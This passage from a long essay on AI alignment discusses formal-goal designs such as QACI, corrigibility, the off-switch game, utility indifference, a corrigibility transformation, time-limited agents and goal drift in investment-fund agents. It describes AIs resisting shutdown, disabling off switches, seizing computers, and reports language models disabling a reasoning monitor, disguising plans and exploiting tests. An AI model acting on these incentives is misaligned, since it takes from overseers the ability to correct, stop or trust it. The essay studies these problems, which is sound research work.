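Leake briefly suggests that designers could perhaps close the gap by ensuring that the AI attains its capabilities in the right order. She doesn't specify the order, but her other remarks imply some of it. The AI should have its final goal before it becomes able to protect a goal, since otherwise it will protect whatever goal it has at the time. It should also understand what its goal entails before it can do much to pursue it. One could add that it should learn how reliable its own judgement is before it makes any decision it can't reverse.

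But these abilities overlap. A chemist who knows how a toxin stops a nerve from firing knows something about both antidotes and poisons. An AI that can predict what a person would write after weeks of thought can probably also predict what would persuade that person to open a door. Designers can decide what an AI reads first, but they have much less control over what it works out.

Leake's one-shot design separates understanding from action more reliably, because the AI has to do all its thinking before its single output. But either people or the AI must still decide when it has thought enough. People can't check its estimates against the true scores, and the AI has only its own judgment of how good those estimates are.

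There is also pressure to stop thinking early. Leake expects other developers to build a dangerous AI within a decade or two, and wants an aligned AI, which is harder to build, to exist first.

### Three early mistakes

Suppose an AI controls a building's electricity and its goal is to keep as many lamps lit as possible for a year. It cuts off a circuit that draws a lot of power and feeds no lamps, but that circuit powers the AI's own computer. The AI makes this mistake because its world-model does not include the AI itself, even though the formula scores every action correctly, including this one.

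A commenter on Leake's post thought that practical systems were moving further from this kind of self-knowledge. The commenter's example was SayCan, a Google system in which a language model directs a robot. It seemed to the commenter to understand its own implementation less well than some robots of the 1990s did. Coding agents now edit their own source code, so the trend has not continued everywhere, but being able to edit its code doesn't mean a system knows which wires it depends on.

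An early AI might also seize computing power to work out what its goal requires. Suppose it could take over a hospital's computers, and the extra thinking would raise its expected score by 0.3. If its goal turns out to count the patients' welfare, the takeover costs it 2 points. With probability *q* that the goal counts the patients, the takeover is worth

0.3 − 2q

and the AI should leave the computers alone if *q* is above 0.15. An AI that has never asked whether its goal might cover patients behaves as if *q* were 0. A little thought on the machine it already had would have prevented the disaster, so it matters a great deal which questions it considers first. For an AI with the π goal, *q* really is 0 and the takeover isn't a mistake. That goal isn't even eventually aligned.

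Overconfidence about what the goal requires is harder to fix, because an overconfident AI sees no reason to think further. Suppose an irreversible act scores 1 if the AI has understood its goal correctly and −10 if it hasn't, while doing nothing scores 0. At a credence *p* that it is right, the act has an expected score of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10

which is positive only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 0.91. An AI with a well-calibrated credence of 0.6 expects −3.4 and waits. If the same AI has the same evidence but mistakenly arrives at 0.99, it expects 0.89 and acts. Its goal and its decision rule are the same in both cases. The act is no safer than before, so the true expectation is still −3.4.

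Even rare mistakes of this kind can determine the outcome, because the AI chooses among many acts. Suppose it considers 1,000 irreversible acts like this one, each deserving a credence of 0.6. It assigns the correct credence to 99% of them and 0.99 to the rest. On average it will approve ten acts, all of them mistakes. If its errors are independent, the chance that it approves none is about 1 in 23,000.

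In the comments on *The formal goal is a pointer*, the commenter who had worried about Mao asked how an AI could avoid a catastrophic mistake before it was clever enough to understand its values, yet still be confident enough to do anything useful. The essay's defender, who blamed most human evil on overconfidence, was 60% confident that an AI would be more rational for its level of intelligence than people are, but would not have staked the fate of the universe on it. When the stakes are as high as in the example, 60% confidence is low enough to be a good reason to wait.

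### Keeping options open

So far, the alternative to acting has been to do nothing forever. An AI that keeps running can also wait, learn more and act later. If it will find out for certain whether the act is right, it will act only if the act is right, so waiting earns 1 point with probability *p*.

| Credence that the act is right | Expected score of acting now | Expected score of learning first | Gain from learning first |
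|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −3.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

At 0.95, acting now is better than never acting, but learning first is better still unless the delay lowers the score by more than 0.5. The advantage of learning first comes from keeping an option open. It follows from maximising the expected score, so the designers don't need to write a rule in favour of caution.

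But this follows only if the AI realises that the act can't be undone and that it will know more later, and if its credence is about right. Overconfidence makes the act look better and further thought look less useful. An AI with a mistaken credence of 0.99 thinks it would gain only 0.1 from learning first, when the true gain is 4.0, so it would act immediately if waiting would lose it 0.2.

Waiting also makes sense only if delay carries little risk. If Leake is right about the other developers, every month of waiting carries some chance that a rival AI takes over, and a well-calibrated AI would count that against waiting. It might then take an irreversible step at a credence of 0.95, with a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong.

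The AI's caution also depends on how highly its goal scores doing nothing. On Leake and Persson's scale of 0 to 1, the act in the example scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and doing nothing scores 10/11. Suppose the hypothetical person's scoring rule gave doing nothing only 0.5, perhaps because the best possible future is so much better than the present. Then, even with no error in the mathematics, an AI that could learn nothing more would take the act whenever its credence that the act was right exceeded 0.5.

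The AI keeps its own options open, and people may not like how it does this. From its point of view, being switched off is irreversible, and so is the launch of a rival. An AI that wants to postpone a decision until it understands its goal better therefore has a reason to stop people from making that decision first. In doing so, it could take away many of their options before it has decided what to do.

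### Traps and the Hippocratic principle

Kosoy, who proposed PreDCA, approaches early mistakes through learning theory. Steven Byrnes's *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* explains her work. Learning theorists measure an algorithm by its regret, which is how far its score falls below that of the best possible algorithm. A trap is a state from which regret must keep growing in proportion to time, whatever the agent does next. Suppose an AI gets 1 point for each day a building's lamps work. If it blows a fuse, it loses a point or two, but if it burns down the building, it falls 100 points behind after 100 days and 1,000 points behind after 1,000 days.

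Most known guarantees for agents that learn by acting assume either that there are no traps or that the agent can rewind and try again. These agents learn what works by trying everything many times, so they would discover a trap by falling into it.

In one paper, Kosoy proposes a remedy called delegative reinforcement learning, in which an AI either acts or lets a person act at each step. The AI takes only actions it is fairly confident the person could take in that situation, and it hands over less often as it learns. Kosoy proved that this agent avoids traps and approaches the best possible performance, assuming the person never falls into a trap and at least sometimes takes the best action.

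People do fall into traps, so in 2021 she proposed a weaker standard, the Hippocratic principle. Under it, the AI should not make things worse, by the user's own expectations, than if the user carried on alone. Anyone who already has such an AI can argue for running it instead of thinking about other designs, because thinking about them is one way of carrying on alone, and running the AI should be at least as good.

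In rough outline, her algorithm for meeting the standard asks the user to work on a task and keep reporting how likely they think they are to succeed or fail within the next hour, the next month and so on. By watching the user, the AI learns what they tend to do and which actions make them more optimistic afterwards. It can't just pick the action that would make them most optimistic, because if they once played Russian roulette and survived, it might conclude that the game was a good idea and have them play it repeatedly.

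The AI draws a few courses of action at random from its prediction of what she would do, and takes the best one. This is a variant of quantilisation, which replaces the search for the best option with a random choice among fairly good ones. Suppose she is right that her chance of disaster in the next hour is at most 1%. If the AI draws five courses of action, its chance of choosing a disastrous one is at most about 5%, even if it always picks the worst of the five by mistake. It takes over for the hour only if it can show that the expected benefit outweighs the extra risk. Then it repeats the comparison.

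Kosoy's scheme would help an AI that was overconfident about its goal. Without it, the AI with the mistaken credence of 0.99 is certain to take the irreversible act, which has a true expected score of −3.4. Suppose a person would take that act in the next hour with a probability of 1%. Under the scheme, the AI could take the act only if it was among the five samples. The probability of that is about 4.9%, so the expected loss falls to about 0.17. This limit depends on what the person would do, so it holds however sure the AI is about its goal, provided that the AI predicts the person accurately.

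The defender of *The formal goal is a pointer* suggested adapting the principle to QACI without referring directly to a person's values and beliefs, since the defender sees avoiding such references as QACI's big advantage over PreDCA. It is hard to see how that could work, because the protection in Kosoy's scheme comes from the person. If the AI instead judges "no worse than the user alone" by its own estimate of the goal, an overconfident AI will be overconfident about that too.

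A more promising adaptation might keep the person but have the AI estimate what she would do instead of how she would score the result. The AI could test these predictions against what she actually did, which it can't do with its estimates of QACI scores. However, it could do only what a person might plausibly have done. This approach therefore suits an assistant better than it suits Leake's one-shot AI, which has to design a successor that no person could design.

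Byrnes has a broader doubt about Kosoy's approach. Kosoy wants to prove that an AI scores well on a carefully chosen standard, and to conclude that it won't do anything that would score badly, such as seizing its own off-switch. To Byrnes this seems too easy, as if it skipped the hard part. Kosoy compares it to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure covers every attack within its assumptions, so nobody has to list the attacks. She adds that proving this about an AI would take hard work, as it does in cryptography.

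Byrnes expects that very capable systems will have to plan their own thinking, and that proving a guarantee for such a system will first require dealing with the possibility that it plans for the wrong thing. Kosoy's guarantees also cover only what the AI sends through its intended output. They don't cover an AI that cuts off its own power or finds a bug in its operating system. She suggests running the AI on data that stays encrypted throughout the computation, which is possible in principle but extremely slow.

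### The sharp left turn

The early mistakes of a formal-goal AI should become rarer as it gets more capable. Much of the worry about AI systems in general is instead that problems will get worse as capability grows. Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that AI systems will at some point work well in domains far beyond their training, including ones that let them reshape the world. He called this the sharp left turn, and predicted that their alignment would not carry over along with their abilities.

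According to Byrnes's reconstruction of the argument in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), open-ended progress needs a source of new ideas, a way to select the good ones, and a way to keep building on them. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have all three, which is how they got from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains. Abilities survive such a change because the world corrects false beliefs. An engineer with a wrong theory of bridges, for example, finds out when the bridge falls down. Nothing in physics corrects a wrong goal in the same way, so an agent can gain a completely new set of options while its goal goes uncorrected.

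Byrnes illustrates this with a story about a demigod named Ev, who designed human beings 100,000 years ago to leave many descendants. She could not make them want descendants as such, so she gave them a liking for sweet food, sex and new places. This worked well in Africa at the time. When she comes back, she finds ice cream, contraceptives and people who explore imaginary landscapes from the sofa. People still have the drives she gave them, but have invented ways to satisfy those drives that she never considered.

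Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope think that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It is usually much easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. Byrnes, for instance, does not know how to make a super-plague, but he firmly opposes anyone making one. If developers can give an AI such preferences at all, the preferences will cover many things that nobody can do yet, and the AI can ask when it is unsure.

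Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to how independently the AI will work. If people take part in every step, they can give feedback on each new option as it appears, but an AI that develops new ideas on its own for months has to stay obedient as its concepts change in ways nobody has tested. He judged that publicly available models in early 2025 did not yet work this independently to any significant degree, so their good behaviour could not settle the question. That judgement needs revisiting for newer systems, but his point about the evidence still applies to any AI that has worked only under close supervision.

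A reader objected that progress depends on huge increases in computing power, so it will be gradual and developers will have time to correct each generation of models. Byrnes answered that human abilities grew enormously over 100,000 years without brains getting larger. He doesn't expect the change in AI to happen overnight, but he expects people to waste the time it gives them.

A formal goal would remove one part of this problem. Soares is concerned with goals that training produces, which may match what people want only in situations like those in training. As such an AI becomes more capable, it may keep its goal but find better ways to serve it, and people then discover that what they wanted was never the best way. A formal goal already gives a score to actions that nobody has thought of, so it doesn't have to be extrapolated to new situations. This is like Ev being able to write "leave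 many descendants" directly into people's heads. Thane Ruthenis's *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* argues that methods that rely on human feedback, or on people being a threat to the AI, would break down at such a transition, but an AI with the right goal would still have it.

Ev would still have had to say what she meant by descendants. Byrnes imagines people replacing their DNA with an artificial molecule that doesn't get cancer. Ev might be delighted or horrified, depending on what she had intended. A complete formula would determine in advance whether these people counted as her descendants, though perhaps not in the way she would have liked.

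Designers would also have to make the AI pursue the formula. Byrnes describes systems that plan using a large world-model learned from data. Programmers then have to find the intended goal within that model, using imperfect methods. Storing a formula in such a system doesn't make the system plan by it, and if the planning comes from training, the original worry still fully applies.

Finally, the feedback that makes abilities generalise can correct only some of a formal-goal AI's beliefs. If it has false beliefs about people, it will make false predictions about them and can learn from the errors. But a false belief about how the hypothetical person would score an action may never lead to a failed prediction, because that person never gives a score. An AI could therefore become extremely good at getting things done while its estimate of the goal improved much more slowly, so it could be powerful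 and mistaken for a long time.

Tests on an early version would be hard to interpret for the same reason. An early formal-goal AI might behave badly in tests even though its formula was right, and its designers would have to decide whether to rewrite the formula or let the AI keep learning. Developers of trained systems have the opposite worry, that a system that behaves well in tests will change once it is more capable.

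## If the formal goal is wrong: correction and its limits

An AI that reliably keeps its goal also keeps any mistake in it. Suppose its designers want it to print the binary digit of π at position 10^10, but they mistype the formula, which now refers to position 10^100. At first the AI can only guess at that digit. A better algorithm will correct a wrong guess, but it won't correct the exponent, because that mistake is in the formula itself. It will only make the AI more certain of the digit at the wrong position. Even if the AI learned from the designers' notes which digit they wanted, it would still print the one at position 10^100.

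Write V(a) for the score the designers would want action *a* to have, U(a) for the score the formula gives it, and Û_t(a) for the AI's estimate of that score at time *t*. The AI's total error has two parts:

V(a) − Û_t(a) = [V(a) − U(a)] + [U(a) − Û_t(a)]

Learning shrinks the second bracket but doesn't change the first, so it can make the AI's behaviour worse. Suppose the designers would score a harmful action at 0.1, but their faulty formula scores it at 0.9. An early AI that relies on what people usually write about such actions might estimate 0.3 and not take the action. Once it understands the formula properly, it will estimate 0.9 and probably take it.

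Under QACI, the AI can't correct some errors that we might expect it to correct. If it mispredicts what the hypothetical person would answer, it has misread the formula and can improve its prediction. But if the person would give a foolish answer, that answer is part of what the formula refers to, and an AI that predicts it perfectly will act on it. Most AIs would hold their starting assumptions about the world as ordinary beliefs, but QACI's designers write them into the formula, so nothing the AI learns later can correct a bad one.

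People could repair a faulty formula if the AI let them. But an AI has the same reasons to guard a faulty goal as a good one, so designers would need to make it corrigible. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI as one that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should also not deceive its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and should build only successors that people can correct too.

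### The off-switch game

One proposal is to leave the AI unsure of what people want, so that it has a reason to listen to them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what that utility is. Given a possible action, the robot can go ahead without asking, switch itself off for a score of 0, or announce the action and give the person a chance to switch it off.

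Suppose the act is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which and vetoes bad acts.

Acting: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

Deferring: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

The robot gains 0.4 by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never scores worse by deferring to a rational person than by taking one of the alternatives, and that it scores strictly better whenever it thinks the act could be either good or bad. The robot loses nothing by letting the person decide, and it learns from a veto that the act was a bad idea.

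The robot defers only because the veto is evidence that the act is bad. It would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning, which is as likely to stop a good act as a bad one. For the same reason, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

Most people are somewhere between the ideal judge and the toddler. Suppose the person makes the wrong call with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad, and the robot has a credence *p* of at least one half that the act is good. Deferring is then worth *p* − *e* and acting is worth 2*p* − 1, so the robot should defer only if

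e < 1 − p

The robot defers only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. At a credence of 0.6, it will defer to someone who errs up to 40% of the time, and at 0.95, up to 5%. Once it knows that the act is worth 1, it acts without asking if there is any chance of a mistaken veto or if waiting would lose any value. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person signals preferences to the robot. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

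Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely unsure of everything. A robot that is less confident than its evidence warrants produces less value for the person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of possible actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and is too inefficient to be useful.

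### Fully updated deference

In the game, the robot can learn about its goal only from the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot is 60% sure that an act is good, and the person's error rate is 5%. The robot could find out for itself whether the act is good, but doing so would lower its payoff by 0.02. Investigating is then worth 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.58 and deferring is worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the robot disables the switch while it is still unsure about the act.

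Eliezer Yudkowsky's problem of fully updated deference generalises this. Once an AI has learned everything it can from people about its goal, it has no further reason to defer to them. If it can foresee reaching that point, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown, which would stop it from finishing learning and then acting on the result.

Designers might try to stop the AI from reaching that point by making it believe it can't learn its goal by watching people, but then it would have no reason to treat their vetoes as evidence about the goal either. And if the AI can never resolve some of its uncertainty about the goal, it will average over the remaining possibilities, which amounts to having a fixed goal.

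This is dangerous if the AI's range of possible goals leaves out the right one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that its makers believe they have programmed to pursue human preferences. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that has to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

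Defenders of uncertainty reply that the problem in these examples is the range of goals the AI considers. Suppose that range includes what people really want and the AI reasons well. If it then refuses to shut down after learning everything, it is right to, even by people's own standards. The reply seems correct, but it doesn't help designers who wanted an off switch because they weren't sure they had got the range right. It might help if the AI will take a long time to learn everything and people can improve its assumptions in the meantime.

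### When people have no better answer

Uncertainty gives an AI a reason to defer only if it thinks the other party knows better. A formal-goal AI is uncertain about an expression whose value is already settled, and people may know no more about that value than the AI does. With the π goal, the person at the switch can only guess whether the AI is about to print the right digit, so *e* is one half. By the rule above, the AI then never gains by deferring, even if it is completely unsure of the digit.

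People do know something useful about QACI. A colleague of the hypothetical person might guess what that person would write and be wrong 20% of the time. An early AI with a credence of 0.6 in its own guess should defer to the colleague. But the colleague's knowledge is limited, and the AI will stop deferring once its credence passes 0.8. It might get there sooner by questioning the colleague once, at length, and then relying on its notes.

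The colleague's veto also carries less information if the formula is wrong. People object to an action because it would be bad for them, but the AI needs evidence of how the formula scores it. If the formula has picked out the wrong data, an action's score is almost unrelated to whether it would be bad for people.

### Making the AI indifferent

The other approach is to change the goal so that the AI accepts correction whether or not people know better. An obvious first step is to subtract points when it deceives the programmers or blocks the off switch. Soares and colleagues object that the AI would still have an incentive to influence the programmers and would look for ways that don't meet the definition of deception. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

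In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong asks what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the explosion.

Soares and colleagues study this idea with a shutdown button. The AI has a normal goal, U_N, and a second goal, U_S, that rewards shutting down. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to it. If shutting down is worth 2, it will try to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it will try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The remedy is to add a correction that makes the two cases equal:

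U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here *a* is the AI's action before it finds out whether anyone has pressed the button. If shutting down is worth 2, the correction is 8, so the AI expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed and won't give up any value to make a press more or less likely. After a press, it can no longer affect the correction, so it does best by shutting down.

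The correction also removes any reason for the AI to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines. One version halts when somebody presses the button, and the other ignores the button but scores 0.01 points higher in normal operation. The AI chooses the second version even if machines that keep running after a press would lose it 1,000 points under U_S, because the correction rises by enough to cancel the loss. An AI that rewrites itself many times could easily lose its off switch.

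A second failure is that the AI gains by having the button pressed after bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The unpressed case is then worth 10, and the correction raises the pressed case to 10 as well, so the AI builds the arm. If it couldn't reach the button, it could commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press it.

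Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of conditional reasoning might fix the second failure, but they saw the first as harder to fix. They also found it hard to define shutting down. If the AI is halfway through constructing a building, stopping its machines at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building might keep part of the AI running for days. The designers of a formal goal would have to define shutdown mathematically for cases like this. They would also have to define the button, and what counts as pressing it, in terms that still apply if the AI's model of the world changes.

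### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a three-step method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible one. An update here means a change to the AI's goal, including shutdown, that people request through a designated channel.

1. With every action, the AI also chooses whether to accept or refuse updates, and refusing is free. It then has no reason to spend effort on blocking the channel.
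2. The AI's new goal rewards each action, at the moment of choice, with the score that the original goal would expect from that action *if the AI refused updates*. The AI gets this reward whether or not it refuses, and it cares only about the current reward.
3. The AI gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting updates.

In symbols, the reward for an action *a* in situation *s* is

R(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the AI accepts updates

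and the same without δ if it refuses. Q is the total future score that the original goal expects.

In Hudson's example, an agent's goal is to reach a target on a grid. Its direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the route would disable the tile. The table uses made-up scores and a bonus of 1.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
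| Go straight, accept updates | 4 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept updates | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If its designers took away the option of refusing, it would press the button first. Under the transformed goal, it goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown, as its designers want.

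Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible as long as the original goal doesn't directly depend on which goal the AI has. The AI also loses no performance before the first request for an update if its actions have the same effects on the outside world whatever goal it holds. This second assumption fails if others can read the AI's goal and respond to it, as the extortionist did in an earlier example. Hudson expects that such responses would usually favour the corrigible AI, because people would be more willing to cooperate with it.

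An extended version aims to ensure that any agents the AI creates are also corrigible. It penalises every action that would create a non-corrigible agent, so someone first has to list those actions. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work.

The experiments cover small grids and language models. One grid had two shutdown tiles, each with a 90% chance of stopping the agent, but only one was a designated channel. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times. With both tiles active, agents with the transformed goal accepted a shutdown through the designated channel in 89% of runs, close to the 90% expected from perfect behaviour. Agents with ordinary training, or with extra rewards for shutting down, did so in less than 10%. Agents that had no option to refuse learned to press a button that disabled the designated tile in 63% of runs. On a second grid, where the update changed which fruit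 the agent picked, a large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation.

Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. This shows that the models can follow such a goal when it is explained to them, but testing an AI trained to have the goal would give stronger evidence. The models still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, since a corrigible AI pursues a bad goal as energetically as any other AI until somebody intervenes.

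The transformation removes the AI's reasons to block updates, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to protect the update channel. Suppose the channel runs through a server that the AI could use for its own calculations. Its rewards are calculated as if it refuses updates, so it can take over the server and lose nothing when the channel stops working. Hudson acknowledges that an AI might prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect. This risk is worryingly similar to that of the construction machines that ignore the button.

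Applying the transformation to QACI would raise a further difficulty. The agents on the grids learned from rewards to predict the original goal's score. An AI with QACI as its goal would receive no such rewards, so its Q would have to come from its own untested estimate.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of equal length. Such an agent doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one, so it wouldn't give anything up to postpone its shutdown. Hudson objects that the agent may perform worse, and that it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. The proposal also fits poorly with a complete formal goal, which scores every outcome and therefore compares long runs with short ones.

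### Who does the correcting

Whoever controls a channel for correcting a bad goal can also use it to replace a good one. Hudson warns that they could redirect an AI from broad social benefit to private interests. This risk is probably the best argument for a permanent goal, and its strength depends on how confident the designers are in their formula.

Suppose the formula is right with probability *r*. If it is wrong, people notice and repair it in time with probability 0.6. There is also a 10% chance that someone misuses the channel and ruins the outcome. A permanent goal then turns out well with probability *r*, and a correctable one with probability

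0.9 × [r + 0.6 × (1 − r)]

With *r* at 0.5, the correctable goal has a 72% chance of a good outcome, compared with 50% for the permanent one. With *r* at 0.95, the correctable goal has an 88% chance, compared with 95% for the permanent one. The two are equal when *r* is about 0.84. These numbers are invented, but many parts of QACI are still placeholders, so it is hard to see how anyone could be 84% sure of it today.

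### A person's reflection inside the formula

Leake would build the correction into the goal before launch. QACI's hypothetical person can throw away a bad scoring rule before any answer becomes final. They could also decide that the AI should obey an off switch, or do nothing except explain how to build a corrigible AI. A researcher at Orthogonal suggested that a version of QACI that scores actions could lead weaker systems to output readable advice instead of taking drastic action.

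This would correct many errors that designers of a simpler goal couldn't fix. If the designers have confused ideas about ethics, for instance, the hypothetical person has a long time to notice. The AI also can't manipulate this person, though it might manipulate a real one.

But the person can correct only what their answer controls. If the formula finds the wrong question data, it never reaches the person's answer. If the person realised that it was a mistake to average the scorings from different hypotheses, they could say so in their answer, but the formula would still average that answer with the others. The person also never sees what the real AI does, so they can't respond to a disaster that nobody anticipated. People outside the formula would see the disaster, but the AI would have no reason to listen to them unless the hypothetical person had asked it to.

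### Agents that expire

Designers could also avoid giving an AI a permanent goal. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency who writes as davidad, has proposed building agents that stop after a set time. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he suggested that the limit for the top-level system might be some number of decades. In later comments, he described top-level agents that run for a few days or so, after which human operators decide whether to deploy them again. These agents hand most tasks to narrower ones with much shorter limits. He marked the original draft as largely outdated in 2024, when the Safeguarded AI programme replaced it.

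For davidad, a system has a shutdown timer if nothing in its reward depends on what happens after the timer runs out. If the timer runs out at time T, the agent maximises the expected value of

r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

and has no reason to persuade anyone to extend its run. He also wants the agent to care a good deal about shutting itself down cleanly and on time, and wants a formal proof that its behaviour meets the specification. An error in the goal would then direct the AI for a few days, and the designers could correct it before the next run.

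Even a time limit of a few days may be too long. An agent that runs a power station until Friday, with no other constraints, would be willing to wear out the turbines by Friday night. It would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it on Wednesday, since people regain control only when the timer runs out.

Critics have found ways in which an agent with a time limit might affect the world after it stops. For example, a robot with ten minutes to fold laundry might build a second AI that will gather resources for years, and promise those resources to someone who helps with the laundry now. Time limits therefore work best if the specification also restricts what the agent may leave behind.

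Leake's design has a stricter time limit than davidad's, because AI₀ halts after a single output. If the hypothetical person thought that AI₁ should expire every few days, the formula could favour that too. But Leake has written that an aligned AI needs to get out of people's hands and improve itself enormously to save the world. An AI that has to wait for permission every few days might lose to the dangerous AIs she expects from other developers.

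This reply depends on how much power it takes to deal with those other developers. davidad wants a stopgap that ends the immediate danger and leaves harder questions for later. He gave his plan only about a 30% chance of working in time. If a limited agent is enough, designers gain little by making the goal permanent. If it isn't, they may have to choose between a permanent goal that could be wrong and a temporary one that is too weak.

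### Alignment as a continuing process

Some critics doubt that developers can finish aligning an AI before launch. Roman Leventov, who argued that people's and AIs' values will drift apart, thinks developers should keep bringing them back together for as long as the AI is in use. Even if a design looked sound, he would want to prepare infrastructure and economic incentives for the appearance of misaligned systems, because the designers might be mistaken.

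Eric Drexler contrasts a single dominant agent, whose goals people may have only one chance to set, with an "agency" of many AI systems that do bounded tasks while people stay involved. A planning model in such an agency treats a goal as a prompt to respond to. It has no lasting goal to defend, so people can change the goal by writing a new prompt.

*Alignment as a Dynamic Process* goes further and argues that there is a substantial probability that general AIs' aims will change fundamentally during their lifetimes. Designers would then need a "meta-function" to guide these aims towards an equilibrium compatible with human values.

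A supporter of formal goals can answer that the meta-function is also a fixed part of the design. If it guides the AI's aims towards the wrong equilibrium, more development will not correct them. This is the same problem as the typing error in the π formula, except that the error is in the meta-function instead of the goal.

The reply to Leventov and Drexler is different because they leave correction to people. Their process continues only while people can understand what the AI is doing and change it if they object. If an AI cares about what the process will conclude, it has a reason to influence the people involved, like the child who chose which parent to ask. If it doesn't care, it needs something like Hudson's transformation to make it cooperate. Orthogonal's researchers believe that a formal goal is the only way to stay confident in an AI once it is too capable for people to supervise.

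Leventov questioned whether anyone needs to build an AI that people can't supervise, and this seems to be the main point of disagreement. As long as people can supervise AI systems, a continuing process can repair mistakes that a permanent formula would preserve. Leake argues for a permanent goal because she expects somebody to build a system that people can't supervise soon, whatever more careful developers do.

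## What has been observed in existing AI agents

Nobody has built an AI with a formal goal, so there are no direct observations of how one behaves. The closest existing system is a language-model agent, which is a model trained on text, connected to tools such as a web browser or a trading account, and left to work through many steps of a task. Its goal has two parts, neither of which is formal. One is an instruction in words, usually in the system prompt, the text that a developer puts ahead of everything else the model reads. The other is whatever tendencies the model acquired in training.

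Evidence from these agents is therefore indirect, and its relevance to a formal-goal AI depends on why an agent fails. If an agent abandons its instruction because it never had a fixed goal, the failure is weak evidence about an AI that has one. If it loses track of the instruction in a long record, a formal-goal AI with limited memory or attention could have a similar problem. An agent may also follow its instruction so literally that it ignores limits its user took for granted, and a formal-goal AI seems even more likely to do that.

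### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the agent received a budget, looked up stocks, and bought and sold them. The companies with fast-growing stocks were all heavy emitters, so the agent could not pursue both goals.

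In one set of runs, the agent worked for 30 steps while receiving news articles and emails that favored the other goal. If its goal was to cut emissions, for example, it might receive a complaint from a pension fund that the fund's environmental policy was hurting retirees. None of the messages included an instruction to change goals, and the researchers tried to avoid any suggestion that the other stocks would serve the agent's own goal better. So if the agent changed its investments, it was probably not because it had a new belief about how to reach its original goal.

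In another set of runs, the system prompt told the agent to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion, then minimise emissions and sell the polluting stocks. The agent had to check the fund's total itself. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps, and the longest version took about 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers scored the ten steps after the switch, and in some runs they added hostile emails.

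They measured drift through action as

drift = φ_baseline − φ_test

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks that fitted its assigned goal. The baseline is a run without pressure or a switch. If an agent invests 90% of its money in low-emission stocks in the baseline and 30% in the test, its drift is 0.6. A separate score, drift through inaction, counts the unsuitable stocks that the agent should have sold and didn't. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 runs.

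| Model | Drift under pressure, with a short prompt to maximise profits | Drift after switching goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.9 | none through action in 240 runs, slight through inaction |
| GPT-4o | above 0.9 | substantial after long profit phases |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | almost all through inaction, unless there were hostile emails too |
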